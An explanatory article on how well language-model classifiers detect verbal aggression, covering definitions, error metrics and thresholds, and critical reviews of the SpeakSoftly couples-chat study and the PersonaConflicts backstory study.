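# How reliably language models detect verbal aggression: false alarms on ordinary disagreement and missed subtle hostility

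## Verbal aggression, written definitions and the two kinds of error

Verbal aggression is language that attacks a person rather than their opinions or work. Insults are the clearest case, but a sarcastic compliment can also be an attack. Publishers, employers and makers of messaging apps have reasons to want software that recognises verbal aggression, because there are too many messages for people to read. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

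A newer approach is to have a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, classify messages. Someone writes a definition of what counts as aggressive and what does not, gives it to the model along with a message, and uses the model's answer as a label. Such a classifier can wrongly flag ordinary disagreement or a blunt request, and it can miss hostility that isn't in the literal words. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so anyone who uses the classifier has to decide which kind is more acceptable.

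### How a message gets its label

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model made to judge content against a written policy. A developer gives the model the policy, which contains the definition and any accompanying rules, along with a piece of content. The model writes out its reasoning and then its decision. A developer who dislikes the decisions can edit the policy and try again. In the version that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the text it will judge. A short added instruction tells the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, so a program only has to read the last word.

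Perspective is an older type of classifier, which developers build by training a model on a large number of labelled examples. As OpenAI points out, changing the policy then means training again. With an LLM, developers can make the same change by editing one sentence of the policy. This is an advantage if the model applies the sentence as written, but it may not.

Some classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a sample comment gets a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0. Somebody then has to pick a threshold, the value above which the software flags a message. By default, the Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, warns users and rejects any comment that scores above 0.8. Researchers have often used 0.7, a choice that Hartmann and colleagues call ad hoc. A reply in a GitHub discussion of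 the company Unitary's toxicity models also suggests starting at 0.7, then adjusting for how many errors of each kind the user can tolerate.

Whether a comment is flagged can depend entirely on the threshold. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that an earlier version of Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, but only 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". Both sentences only express agreement. A site with a threshold of 80% would have published both, while a very cautious site with a threshold of 30% would have flagged only the first.

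A developer can ask an LLM for a score too. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the small model Falcon-7b. The models labelled 3,480 social media comments that crowdworkers had marked as toxic or not, and did three other labelling tasks. Prompting for numbers instead of labels lowered accuracy for most models and tasks. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may well do better. Their scores still call for caution, because an LLM produces "0.7" as text, the same way it produces any other word, and nothing guarantees that seven in ten messages with that score are aggressive.

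### Attacking a person, attacking a position

The distinction between person and position comes from communication research. In 1986 Infante and Wigley described verbal aggressiveness as a personality trait that disposes people to attack the self-concepts of others (roughly, their sense of who they are and what they are worth) "instead of, or in addition to, their positions on topics of communication". Argumentativeness is a related trait, a readiness to argue for positions on controversial questions and to attack the positions that other people hold. The two traits differ in what is attacked, or the locus of attack, a term that Croucher, DeMaris and colleagues take from earlier work on the traits in *Assessing the Factorial Complexity of the Verbal Aggressiveness Scale*.

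Because the definition includes the words "in addition to", a message can correctly criticize every line of a budget and still count as verbally aggressive if it ends by calling the budget's author an idiot.

Suppose two colleagues are arguing about a budget. "This budget is stupid. You left out the rent again" attacks the budget, while "You are stupid. You left out the rent again" attacks the colleague. The topic, the temper and nearly all the words are the same. Both remarks contain "you" and "stupid", so the presence of either word doesn't show which remark is the personal attack.

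"I disagree with every line of this and I'm furious that you sent it out" is angry, but it doesn't attack anyone's character or ability. "I'm sure this was the best you could do" is calm and contains no rude words, yet in most offices the recipient would hear contempt. (Between close friends it might be sincere comfort.) A classifier that relied on anger or vocabulary would wrongly flag the first sentence and miss the second. Similarly, adding "if you can manage that" to the blunt request "Send me the file by noon" turns it into a dig.

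Even Infante and Wigley's Verbal Aggressiveness Scale does not follow the definition of verbal aggression perfectly. It has 20 statements, which people rate from "almost never true" to "almost always true" of themselves. Several follow the definition closely, such as one about taking care not to attack people's intelligence when attacking their ideas. Others fit less well. One is about yelling and screaming when nothing else works, which describes how someone speaks but not what they attack. Another is about telling people they are unreasonable when they refuse an important task without good reason, which many people would call fair criticism.

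Croucher and colleagues gave the scale to 185 people. After they dropped five troublesome statements, the remaining fifteen fell into two groups, one about refraining from attack and the other about actively sparing and supporting other people's feelings. The two groups correlated at only about 0.40. The sample is small, and earlier studies disagree over which half of the scale better predicts what people actually say to each other. Still, the result suggests that a lack of warmth is different from an attack, and a classifier could easily mistake one for the other. For example, "Send me the file by noon" neither supports nor attacks the recipient's self-esteem.

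People without training in the subject may also confuse arguing with verbal aggression. *Must Arguments Be Explicit And Violent* (1998) considers two reasons why they might associate arguing with destruction. They may have a deep-seated prejudice that makes them see danger in any argument, or they may just mean something different by "argument" than scholars do. Either would matter for a classifier, because developers score classifiers against ordinary raters' judgements.

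*A Survey on Online Aggression* (Mane, Kundu and Sharma, 2023) defines cyber-aggression as intentional harmful behaviour online, whether overt or covert. Including covert forms is useful because, by the survey's own comparison, only two of nine earlier definitions did so. The requirement of intent is harder to apply, because a classifier typically gets one message and perhaps a few lines before it. It cannot directly observe what the writer intended, or a trait that shows over years. A written definition for a classifier therefore works better if it is based on whether the message attacks a person. Raters can judge that at least partly from the text, though they will sometimes disagree.

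### Toxicity covers different ground

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The definition doesn't specify whom or what the comment must attack, so it can cover comments that are not verbal aggression. Take a reply on a town's planning forum: "This is the dumbest proposal I have ever read and it belongs in the bin." The reply is toxic under this definition because it is rude and may well drive the proposal's author off the forum. It is not verbal aggression, since it attacks the proposal and makes no claim about the person who wrote it. The author will probably take it personally, but a definition of verbal aggression that counted all criticism its recipient took personally would include almost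 all criticism.

Perspective also offers separate scores for insults and threats, and "insult" sounds closer to verbal aggression. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each of these attributes in one sentence and never explains how they relate to toxicity as a whole. They also found that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for labelling the training data let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. So the model learned a broader category than the published definition describes.

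The departure condition is also a problem because it depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees than others. Perspective cannot account for such differences because it scores a short text in isolation, so the same words get the same score whoever wrote or received them. Its documented errors include false alarms, such as marking replies that oppose hate speech as hateful, and misses, such as hate speech that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge.

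Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its definition will outlast the service because researchers used Perspective's scores to label some of the most influential datasets in the field and then tested other systems against those labels.

### Counting the errors

To count errors, one needs something to count against. Reference labels are human judgements of the same messages, and every measure below is relative to them. Suppose that a company runs a classifier over 1,000 messages (the numbers are invented):

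| | Aggressive under the reference labels | Acceptable under the reference labels | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier flags the message | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all messages that are aggressive: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of aggressive messages that the classifier flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The 10 that it lets pass are false negatives, or misses.
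- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. Those 95 are false positives, or false alarms.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are aggressive: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

It is easy to hear "a false-positive rate of 10%" and conclude that nine flags in ten are right. In the table seven flags in ten are wrong, because acceptable messages outnumber aggressive ones by nineteen to one and even a small share of them makes a large pile. The general relation is:

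precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are both aggressive and flagged, here 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The denominator adds the share that are acceptable but flagged, 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, for a total of 0.135. Dividing 0.04 by 0.135 again gives about 30%.

By this formula, a classifier can have high precision in a study and low precision in an office. Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework*, built a dataset from Chinese comment threads under highly controversial videos, and about 53% of the comments are labelled as explicit or implicit attacks. At that prevalence, the invented classifier would have a precision of 90%. In an office where one message in a hundred is an attack, its precision would be about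 7%. This assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both settings. They rarely are exactly, but the effect of prevalence is so large that the assumption hardly matters.

Plain accuracy hides all this. The classifier in the table agrees with the reference labels on 895 messages out of 1,000, and a program that never flagged anything would agree on 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for such cheap agreement:

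kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The classifier flags 13.5% of messages, and the reference labels mark 5% as aggressive. Two labelers flagging messages independently at these rates would both flag a message 0.135 × 0.05 = 0.7% of the time and both pass one 0.865 × 0.95 = 82.2% of the time, so they would agree on about 83% of messages by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.39 for the classifier. It is exactly 0 for the program that never flags anything and 1 for perfect agreement.

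Zheng and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4 and the consensus of five human annotators on 200 comments. That is high, but one pair of figures behind the average looks wrong. They give a kappa of 0.91 and a raw agreement of 0.90 for whether a comment is an attack at all, and kappa cannot exceed raw agreement on the same data.

Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is low. In the table it is 0.43. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human labels for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

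Raising the threshold lowers the counts in the top row of the table. Suppose a stricter setting flags 25 of the aggressive messages and 19 of the acceptable ones. The false-positive rate falls to 2% and precision rises to 57%, but recall drops to 50%. The company now has 76 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more aggressive messages.

### What each error costs

Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If a false alarm does harm F, a miss does harm M, and the probability that a message is aggressive is p, then flagging it does an expected harm of (1 − p) × F and letting it pass does an expected harm of p × M. Flagging is the better choice when p is above F / (F + M). The threshold should be 0.5 if the two harms are equal and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. This calculation needs a real probability, and Perspective's score is a poor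 substitute. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues find that it corresponds neither to how common toxicity is nor to how severe a comment is.

False alarms do the most harm when the output is a report to an employer or a school. In the example, 95 of the 135 reports would accuse someone over an acceptable message. That person would have to answer for it, and perhaps have a note on file even after the matter is cleared up. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an employee who writes 1,000 acceptable messages a year can expect one false report a year. Schools have an extra difficulty. *The assessment of argumentativeness and verbal aggressiveness in adolescent populations* found that children, unlike adults, do not perceive the two traits as independent, so a pupil who confirms that a classmate was "aggressive" may mean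 that the classmate argued. A miss can leave someone exposed to continued abuse, especially if managers take the lack of a report as proof that nothing happened, but the target can still complain in person. A falsely accused employee has no similar way to get around the error, which is a strong reason for a human to read the message and the thread before any report goes out.

When a classifier is used to remove posts, the harms of the two errors are closer to equal. A false alarm deletes somebody's argument, and other readers never learn it existed. A miss leaves the attack up for its target and others to read, and Mane and colleagues list distress, anxiety and fear among the effects of such exposure. Here it makes sense to use the classifier to sort the moderation queue, one of the uses Jigsaw names for Perspective, and to leave doubtful cases to moderators.

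A private suggestion to the sender is the mildest use of a detector. Jigsaw lists feedback to commenters among Perspective's purposes, and some tools for couples offer rewordings based on nonviolent communication, a method of phrasing complaints as feelings and needs. If the sender can ignore the suggestion, a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a miss leaves the message as it would have been without the tool, which is a reason to set a low threshold. But senders who see too many pointless warnings will stop reading them, and someone repeatedly warned about fair complaints may eventually stop complaining.

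## A detector inside couples' arguments: SpeakSoftly

In *SpeakSoftly* (April 2026), Chan, Lan and colleagues describe a chat application of the same name that gives couples private suggestions about their messages. When someone presses send, the software holds the message and passes it, with a written definition of verbal aggression, to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a Google model the team chose partly for its speed. If the model finds no aggression, the message goes straight to the partner. Otherwise a pop-up that only the sender can see appears, in most versions with a suggested rewording. The sender can use the suggestion, write something else, or press "skip" to send the original.

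The definition rests on nonviolent communication (NVC), which objects to much more than attacks on people. Several of the detector's likely errors start there.

### What nonviolent communication asks of a speaker

Someone using Nonviolent Communication says what they observed, what they feel, which need lies behind the feeling, and what they would like the other person to do. In *The Heart of Nonviolent Communication (NVC)*, the method's founder, the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg, gives the example of a mother who finds her teenage son's dirty socks around the living room. She tells him where she saw the socks, that she is irritated, and that she needs more order in the rooms they share. Then she asks if he would be willing to put the socks in his room or in the washing machine. She doesn't call him lazy or order him to tidy up.

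The observation has to be free of judgement. Rosenberg (2015), in *Nonviolent Communication*, counts blame, labels, criticism and comparisons as judgements, as well as insults. Even "good man" is an evaluation, because it sums a person up instead of describing what he did. Calling a budget stupid also breaks the rule, although it isn't verbal aggression. Words like "always" and "never" are acceptable when they are literally true, but they become evaluations when the speaker exaggerates. Nobody can tell from the message alone whether "You never call" is an observation or an evaluation.

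Requests and demands are even harder to tell apart. For Rosenberg, a demand carries an open or hidden threat of blame or punishment, and you can recognise one by how the speaker reacts to a refusal. In one example, Jack tells his friend Jane that he is lonely and would like her to spend the evening with him, and she answers that she is too tired. The same message from Jack was a demand if he then calls her selfish, but a request if he accepts that she needs rest. Manske and Manske (2019), in *The 4 Components of Nonviolent Communication*, define a demand as including a threat of punishment or a promise of reward. This definition is easier to apply to a text, but only when the speaker states the threat or promise explicitly.

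This is not much of a problem for a speaker, who knows what they intend. Rosenberg places the essence of the method in people's awareness of the four components and "not in the actual words that are exchanged", but a classifier has only the words. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) put the method's principles into the instructions for a chatbot's own replies. This use suits the method better, because the model has to avoid blame but doesn't have to detect it in anyone else's messages. Conversations escalated less often in their tests, though language models played the users and did the scoring.

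### The detection prompt

SpeakSoftly has three modes, each with its own prompt, which Chan and colleagues print in an appendix. Basic Reminder shows a fixed warning that it has detected verbal aggression. Neutral Guide adds an explanation and a suggested rewording in a detached tone. Empathetic Guide does the same in a warm tone, and awards a thumbs-up and points when the sender revises a flagged message.

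Under the Basic Reminder prompt, the model sorts each message into one of two categories. The category that triggers a warning covers "direct personal judgments, labeling, commands, or accusations" aimed at the partner. The examples are "You are just selfish," "You are useless" and "You must listen to me."

Judgements and labels are close to the usual meaning of verbal aggression, but commands are not. They presumably come from Rosenberg's warning about demands, though the prompt leaves out his test for a demand, which is how the speaker reacts to a refusal. "Text me when you land" and "Pick up some milk" are both commands. A model that flagged either would be applying the definition as written, so the fault would lie in the definition. The prompt adds that destructive messages seriously damage the relationship. It is unclear whether that is a further condition, which would exclude harmless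 commands like these, or a comment on everything in the list.

Including accusations in the definition is a problem because some of them are true. "You took money out of our account without telling me" is an accusation, but it may also be an important complaint. If the partner dismisses it with "I'm sorry you see it that way", the reply contains nothing on the definition's list. The definition may therefore favour the partner who stays calm over the one with the grievance.

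The prompt also covers "very obvious sarcasm and taunts intended to hurt", so missing a subtle dig does not count as an error. Suppose a couple sends 20 messages that attack the partner, 8 of them through subtle sarcasm, and the classifier flags only the other 12. Its recall is 100% if the reference labels follow the prompt, but 60% if they count every attack on a person. The phrase "intended to hurt" also makes the label depend on the sender's intent.

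The list omits threats, although Chan and colleagues name them among the destructive patterns that couples need to address. Before building the application, they interviewed nine people about their arguments. The prompt doesn't mention threatening to break up or dismissing a partner with "whatever", though two of the nine described doing so in the heat of the moment.

Everything else belongs to the normal range, which the prompt describes as "the vast majority of cases", including greetings, flirting and negative feelings expressed without a personal attack. One example is "You'll be the death of me one day, hmph!" The prompt also includes an instruction to intervene as little as necessary. Both instructions should work like a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses. That makes sense for a couple's ordinary chat, but Chan and colleagues recruited couples who often had verbally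 aggressive arguments by text and asked them to use the application while arguing, when attacks are presumably much more common. The model returns no score, so a developer who wants a different balance has to reword the prompt instead of moving a threshold.

The modes also differ in what the model is meant to detect. The Neutral Guide prompt has nearly the same definition as Basic Reminder. The Empathetic Guide prompt leaves out sarcasm and treats joking and expressing one's own grievances as normal. Comparing the modes therefore means comparing slightly different detectors as well as different advice.

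### Eight messages worked by hand

The messages below are invented, and the labels come from reading the prompts, not from running the model. "Open" means the wording supports either answer.

| Message | Basic Reminder and Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide | Attack on the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A second car is a waste of money and I won't agree to it." | Pass | Pass | No |
| "You promised to call the landlord and you didn't." | Open: accusation or normal statement | Open: accusation or grievance | No |
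| "Put your phone away and come to dinner." | Flag: command | Flag: command | No |
| "You absolute muppet. Love you." | Open: label or affection | Open: label or joke | Probably not |
| "Wow, you lost the keys again. What a genius I married." | Flag: very obvious sarcasm | Open: sarcasm not listed | Yes |
| "Don't worry about the dishes, I know you find them difficult." | Pass: sarcasm not obvious | Pass | Probably |
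| "I've stopped expecting you to understand money." | Open: judgement or the sender's own feeling | Open, for the same reason | Yes |
| "Fine. Maybe we should break up." | Pass: threats not listed | Pass | No, but possibly a threat |

In the first two modes, the wording determines the result for five of the eight messages. Two of those results look wrong for a tool meant to catch attacks, because the call to dinner gets a warning and the dig about the dishes goes through.

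The three open messages cause a different problem. Two careful people could apply the same prompt to the complaint about the landlord and reach opposite labels, so neither answer from the model would be clearly wrong. Adding a rule to the prompt could settle it, for example that a complaint about something the partner did is acceptable unless it also insults the partner. A rule like that wouldn't settle "You absolute muppet", because its meaning depends on the couple. *Words Like Knives*, by Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, studies how a relationship's history changes the way people and models perceive a message. The remark about money is hard because the sender phrases a judgement of the partner's ability as a report of their own expectations, and a sentence that starts with "I" can still be contemptuous.

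### What the couples reported

Eighteen couples took part, but Chan and colleagues excluded five people whose screens were too small. The remaining 31 had an average age of about 24. Over eight days, each couple had four arguments of up to 16 minutes in the application, one with no intervention and one in each of the three modes. The partners listed topics they disagreed about and rated how upsetting each one was, and the researchers used only those rated in the middle of the range. Over the next four weeks, couples could use the application when a real conflict came up, and 14 people used all three modes this way.

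After each session, the participants filled in a questionnaire with seven-point scales. These are the median scores from the simulated arguments, with an asterisk where a mode did significantly better than no intervention:

| | No intervention | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour and interaction | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71* | 5.71* |
| Thoughts and emotions | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00* |
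| Quality of the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67* | 5.67* |

The advice seems to have helped, at least in the couples' own opinion, but the bare warning made no significant difference on any measure. Chan and colleagues conclude that both guides significantly reduced verbal aggression, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Four of the seven questions behind the behaviour score ask whether the participant's or the partner's verbal aggression decreased, so the score records impressions, and the researchers report no count of aggressive messages in the chats. Even after the session with no intervention, the median score was 5, one point above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were inclined to report improvement anyway. That session also came before the other three, according to the diagram of the procedure, so some of the later gain could be due to practice.

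The real conflicts produced too little data for statistical tests. About 70% of participants ranked Empathetic Guide as the most effective mode, but several said in interviews that its long messages were easy to ignore in a heated argument, when the shorter Neutral Guide was more practical. Couples were rightly allowed to keep any conflict off the application if it felt too private, so some of the worst arguments are probably missing from the data.

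The comments that Chan and colleagues report rarely mention wrong flags or missed attacks. Most criticisms are about the advice. One participant worried that detailed interventions would make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality", and two found the suggestions repetitive. The closest thing to a disputed flag comes from a participant who had not considered their words too harsh until the assistant pointed out that they could weigh heavily on the partner, and who avoided such phrases afterwards. Without the message, it is impossible to tell whether the flag was correct or a false alarm that a conscientious person took to heart.

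The lack of reported errors is weak evidence that there were few. Chan and colleagues quote four of their interview questions, and none is directly about wrong or missing warnings. A sender is also unlikely to notice a miss, because nothing appears on the screen.

Some of the flagged messages also weren't natural. One participant deliberately typed the harsh things they would say in a real fight, to see how the application would reword them. Another wanted to collect thumbs-ups, which Empathetic Guide gives only after it has flagged something the person wrote. Blatant messages of this kind are probably the easiest to detect.

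### The missing error rates

Chan and colleagues did not measure the detector's accuracy. Neither the paper nor its appendices contain reference labels, so there is no recall, precision or false-positive rate. They also don't report how many messages the application flagged or how often senders pressed "skip". They write that LLMs can effectively identify verbal aggression in complex conflicts, but the only work they cite in that sentence is a general overview of language models.

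The best direct evidence is two real flagged messages, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the senders. In one, the sender complains that "you haven't said a single thing all day" and asks how they are supposed to know what their partner has been up to. The other reads "You just don't want to reply to me, that's all it is." Neither message contains an insult or a command, though the second guesses at a motive. Both make accusations, so the flags are defensible under the prompt. A rater looking for attacks on a person would probably not flag the first and might not flag the second. Chan and colleagues call the messages representative. If they are, the detector may raise many false alarms under the narrower definition, but two messages are far too few to estimate a rate.

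The same pair shows why better conversations are weak evidence that the detector is accurate. In the first case, the suggested message mentions the partner's silence, expresses the sender's worry and asks for a short account of the day. It is kinder and clearer than the original, and the partner may well have responded better to it, even if the original was a fair complaint and the flag a false alarm. Questionnaire scores can also be good when the detector misses hostility, because a couple can benefit from three helpful suggestions even if the detector misses five quiet insults.

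The effect of detection in the two successful modes is also hard to separate from the effect of their other features. Both include a button called NVC-Guide, which makes the model analyse the 20 most recent messages and explain the partners' feelings and needs. Participants praised the button, which works whether or not the detector has flagged anything. Only Basic Reminder consists of just detection and a warning.

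The weak result for Basic Reminder doesn't show that its detector was bad, because even a perfectly accurate warning might be useless to a furious person who can't think of another way to say what they mean. The warning "Verbal aggression detected" is also poor nonviolent communication, because it evaluates what the person wrote instead of describing it. In one of the book's exercises, Rosenberg marks "Henry is aggressive" as an evaluation and suggests describing what Henry did instead.

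A fairer test of what detection contributes would give some couples the same advice on randomly chosen messages. If their conversations improved just as much, detection would have added nothing. To measure the detector's errors, people would still have to label the messages, including those it didn't flag.

The study ran from June to September 2025, and newer models are probably better at recognising sarcasm. That would help with messages the prompt doesn't clearly cover, but not where its instructions are clear and produce the wrong result. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would still flag the call to dinner and let the dig about the dishes through.

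## The same message under two relationship histories: PersonaConflicts

A detector like SpeakSoftly's judges a message without knowing the couple's history. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen and colleagues tested how much that history matters by pairing each conversation with two opposite accounts of the relationship and comparing how people and language models judged the same words. In one example, a mother, Mel, tells her daughter Lina, "You should spend more time at home with me." Mel may just want company if she is grieving, but if she has controlled Lina for years, the remark may be another attempt to control her.

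Earlier work looked at the type of relationship, since friends can say things to each other that a boss can't say to an employee. *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023) estimates that about 19% of appropriate messages could seem inappropriate in another context. Shen and colleagues kept the type of relationship fixed (Mel is always Lina's mother) and changed only its history.

### Writing the dialogues and the backstories

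Real arguments between relatives or partners are private, so Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 5,772 fictional dialogues in PersonaConflicts. The characters come from Sotopia, a simulation framework with 40 fictional people of various ages and personalities. The researchers paired them in 74 plausible relationships, about a third each between friends, partners and relatives. Every dialogue starts from a scenario about a human need on Rosenberg's list, such as respect.

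For the dialogues with conflict, GPT-4 received a list of ways of speaking that the nonviolent communication framework considers harmful: judgements, unfavourable comparisons, denials of responsibility, demands or threats, and talk of what someone deserves. Each character could use only one of these, in at most two turns, and the conflict had to be "extremely subtle". For the dialogues without conflict, GPT-4 had to write neutral remarks that would mean different things under different relationship histories.

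For each finished dialogue, GPT-4 then wrote two backstories about the same character, each at most a paragraph long. One makes that character's words easier to excuse, and the other makes them look worse. The backstories could shift blame between the characters, hint at manipulation, or make the relationship extremely toxic or extremely loving, but they could not mention the conversation itself.

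The prompt illustrates this with a mother, Mel, and her daughter, Lina. Lina asks to go to a friend's place at the weekend, and Mel refuses because Lina has already been out once that week. In the incriminating version, Mel is toxic and controlling. In the excusing version, she is caring, and Lina has lied about going out and got drunk with friends. The prompt also suggests that Mel might recently have lost a friend and want her daughter's company.

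Shen and colleagues asked whether a message was "problematic", meaning that it could harm the listener. This is broader than verbal aggression. Mel's remark doesn't attack Lina's character or abilities under either backstory, although it could easily hurt her under one of them. For other messages, whether there is an attack at all can depend on the history. "You look better in the other dress", another example from the prompts, is useful advice from a friend with good taste but may well be a dig from a partner who constantly criticises the listener's looks.

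### How far the backstory moved people

Shen and colleagues recruited 91 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They used 120 of the conversations, each with two backstories, and had two people rate each of the 240 versions. Of the raters, 55 read only incriminating backstories and 36 read only excusing ones. Raters first answered some questions about the conversation as a whole, then rated how problematic each turn was on a four-point scale and said whether it would make the listener feel worse, the same or better.

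The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| With the incriminating backstory, raters found ... | Cohen's d |
|---|---:|
| the character's individual turns more problematic | 0.23 |
| the character a more problematic communicator overall | 0.55 |
| the character's way of communicating less understandable | 0.61 |
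| the character's intentions more negative | 0.65 |
| the character less deserving of sympathy | 0.92 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 0.23 would mean that a random turn read with an incriminating backstory got a higher rating than a random turn read with an excusing one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the backstory had no effect. The figure is 65% for the judgement of the whole conversation and 74% for sympathy. So an incriminating backstory made people think much worse of the speaker, but only slightly worse of a typical message.

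Some judgements probably changed much more than the average, because the instructions limited each character to two hostile turns, even in a conflict, and a backstory can't much change how an ordinary remark is judged. Shen and colleagues don't report how many turns went from acceptable to problematic, which is what a developer would most like to know. No raters read the conversations without a backstory, so it is unclear whether the excusing backstories made the judgements milder or the incriminating ones made them harsher. The backstories were also designed to be opposites, and the effect should be smaller in most real relationships, which are more mixed.

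Shen and colleagues argue that the backstory affects people's judgments partly through sympathy, because people who sympathised with a character also found that character less problematic. This is plausible, but the same people gave both ratings in the same sitting, so someone who found Mel's words harmful may have lost sympathy for her because of them.

### How often people agreed

Two people who had read the same backstory often disagreed about the same turn. Shen and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

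alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is read like Cohen's kappa, but it can also treat ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. When raters judged how problematic a turn was, alpha was 0.44 with incriminating backstories and 0.34 with excusing ones, meaning they disagreed 56% and 66% as much as they would have by chance. Their raw agreement was about 80% in both groups, but that figure includes agreement by chance.

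Raters also picked the kind of harmful or constructive communication in each turn. When Shen and colleagues scored one rater's labels against the other's, the F1 for moralistic judgements was about 0.62 with incriminating backstories and 0.65 with excusing ones. For demands it fell from 0.44 to 0.16. Demands may have been rarer with excusing backstories, which tends to lower F1. But the drop also fits Rosenberg's view that a demand depends on how the speaker takes a refusal. "You should spend more time at home with me" could be a demand or a wish, and raters who know that Mel is grieving could reasonably be unsure which. A written definition that covers commands, as SpeakSoftly's does, therefore relies on a distinction that people draw much less consistently than they recognise judgements.

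### What the models did with the same information

Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, LLaMA-4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same rating task under three conditions: the turn alone, the turn with the whole conversation, and the turn with the whole conversation and the backstory. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for the models' ratings of how problematic each turn was. An asterisk marks a significant change from the column to its left.

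| Model and backstory the raters had read | Turn alone | With conversation | With backstory too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, excusing | 43.57 | 45.96* | 48.07 |
| GPT-4o, incriminating | 41.59 | 42.98 | 45.56* |
| LLaMA-4, excusing | 42.66 | 48.08* | 49.38 |
| LLaMA-4, incriminating | 43.83 | 52.75* | 37.38* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, excusing | 42.73 | 45.99* | 46.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, incriminating | 42.11 | 45.33* | 37.37* |

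These scores are very low next to the F1 of a yes-or-no classifier, but the task was harder. The model had to choose the right rating out of four, and answering 3 when the label was 4 counted as just as wrong as answering 1. The reference labels were also averages of ratings from two people who often disagreed. If one gave a 2 and the other a 3, the average was 2.5, which isn't on the scale, and Shen and colleagues don't explain how they handled such cases.

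Including the conversation helped in all six rows, though the gain for GPT-4o in the second row wasn't significant. This makes sense because a model given only one turn has to rely mostly on its wording, which can mislead. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that LLM labelers treated second-person address as toxicity in online comments.

Backstories were much less reliable. Excusing backstories brought small gains, none of them significant. Incriminating ones raised GPT-4o's score by about 2.6 points but lowered Gemini's by 8 and LLaMA-4's by more than 15.

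In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, LLaMA-4 and Gemini rated messages with incriminating backstories more harshly than people did, by an average of 0.25 and 0.10 points respectively. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that the models may have taken details in these backstories as justification and so rated harmful messages too leniently.

A better explanation, at least for LLaMA-4, is that the backstory moved its ratings in the right direction but too far. If people who know that Mel is controlling rate her remark 3, and the model also gives it a 3 after reading only the conversation, then a backstory that moves the model to 4 turns a correct answer into a wrong one. LLaMA-4 was probably already about as harsh as people who had read an incriminating backstory before it learned anything bad about the speaker. In the first two columns it hadn't seen any backstory, so its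 answers should be essentially the same in both of its rows, and only the human labels differ. When it was given the conversation, those answers matched the people who had read incriminating backstories better than the people who had read excusing ones, 52.75 against 48.08.

The prompt may have made this worse. The instructions about backstories include worked examples, one of which is Mel's sentence, rated 4 if the speaker has been emotionally controlling and 2 if the speaker is grieving. Two other sentences also get a 4 whenever the speaker is unpleasant. A model that copied this pattern would give a 4 to almost anything a controlling mother said, whereas the human raters changed their view of a typical turn only slightly. The examples seem to have come only with the backstories, so their effect can't be separated from that of the backstories themselves. They can't be the whole explanation,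 because GPT-4o improved with the same instructions and its average rating was close to people's. Gemini's shift of 0.10 is also rather small for a loss of 8 points, so Gemini probably made errors in both directions that partly cancelled out.

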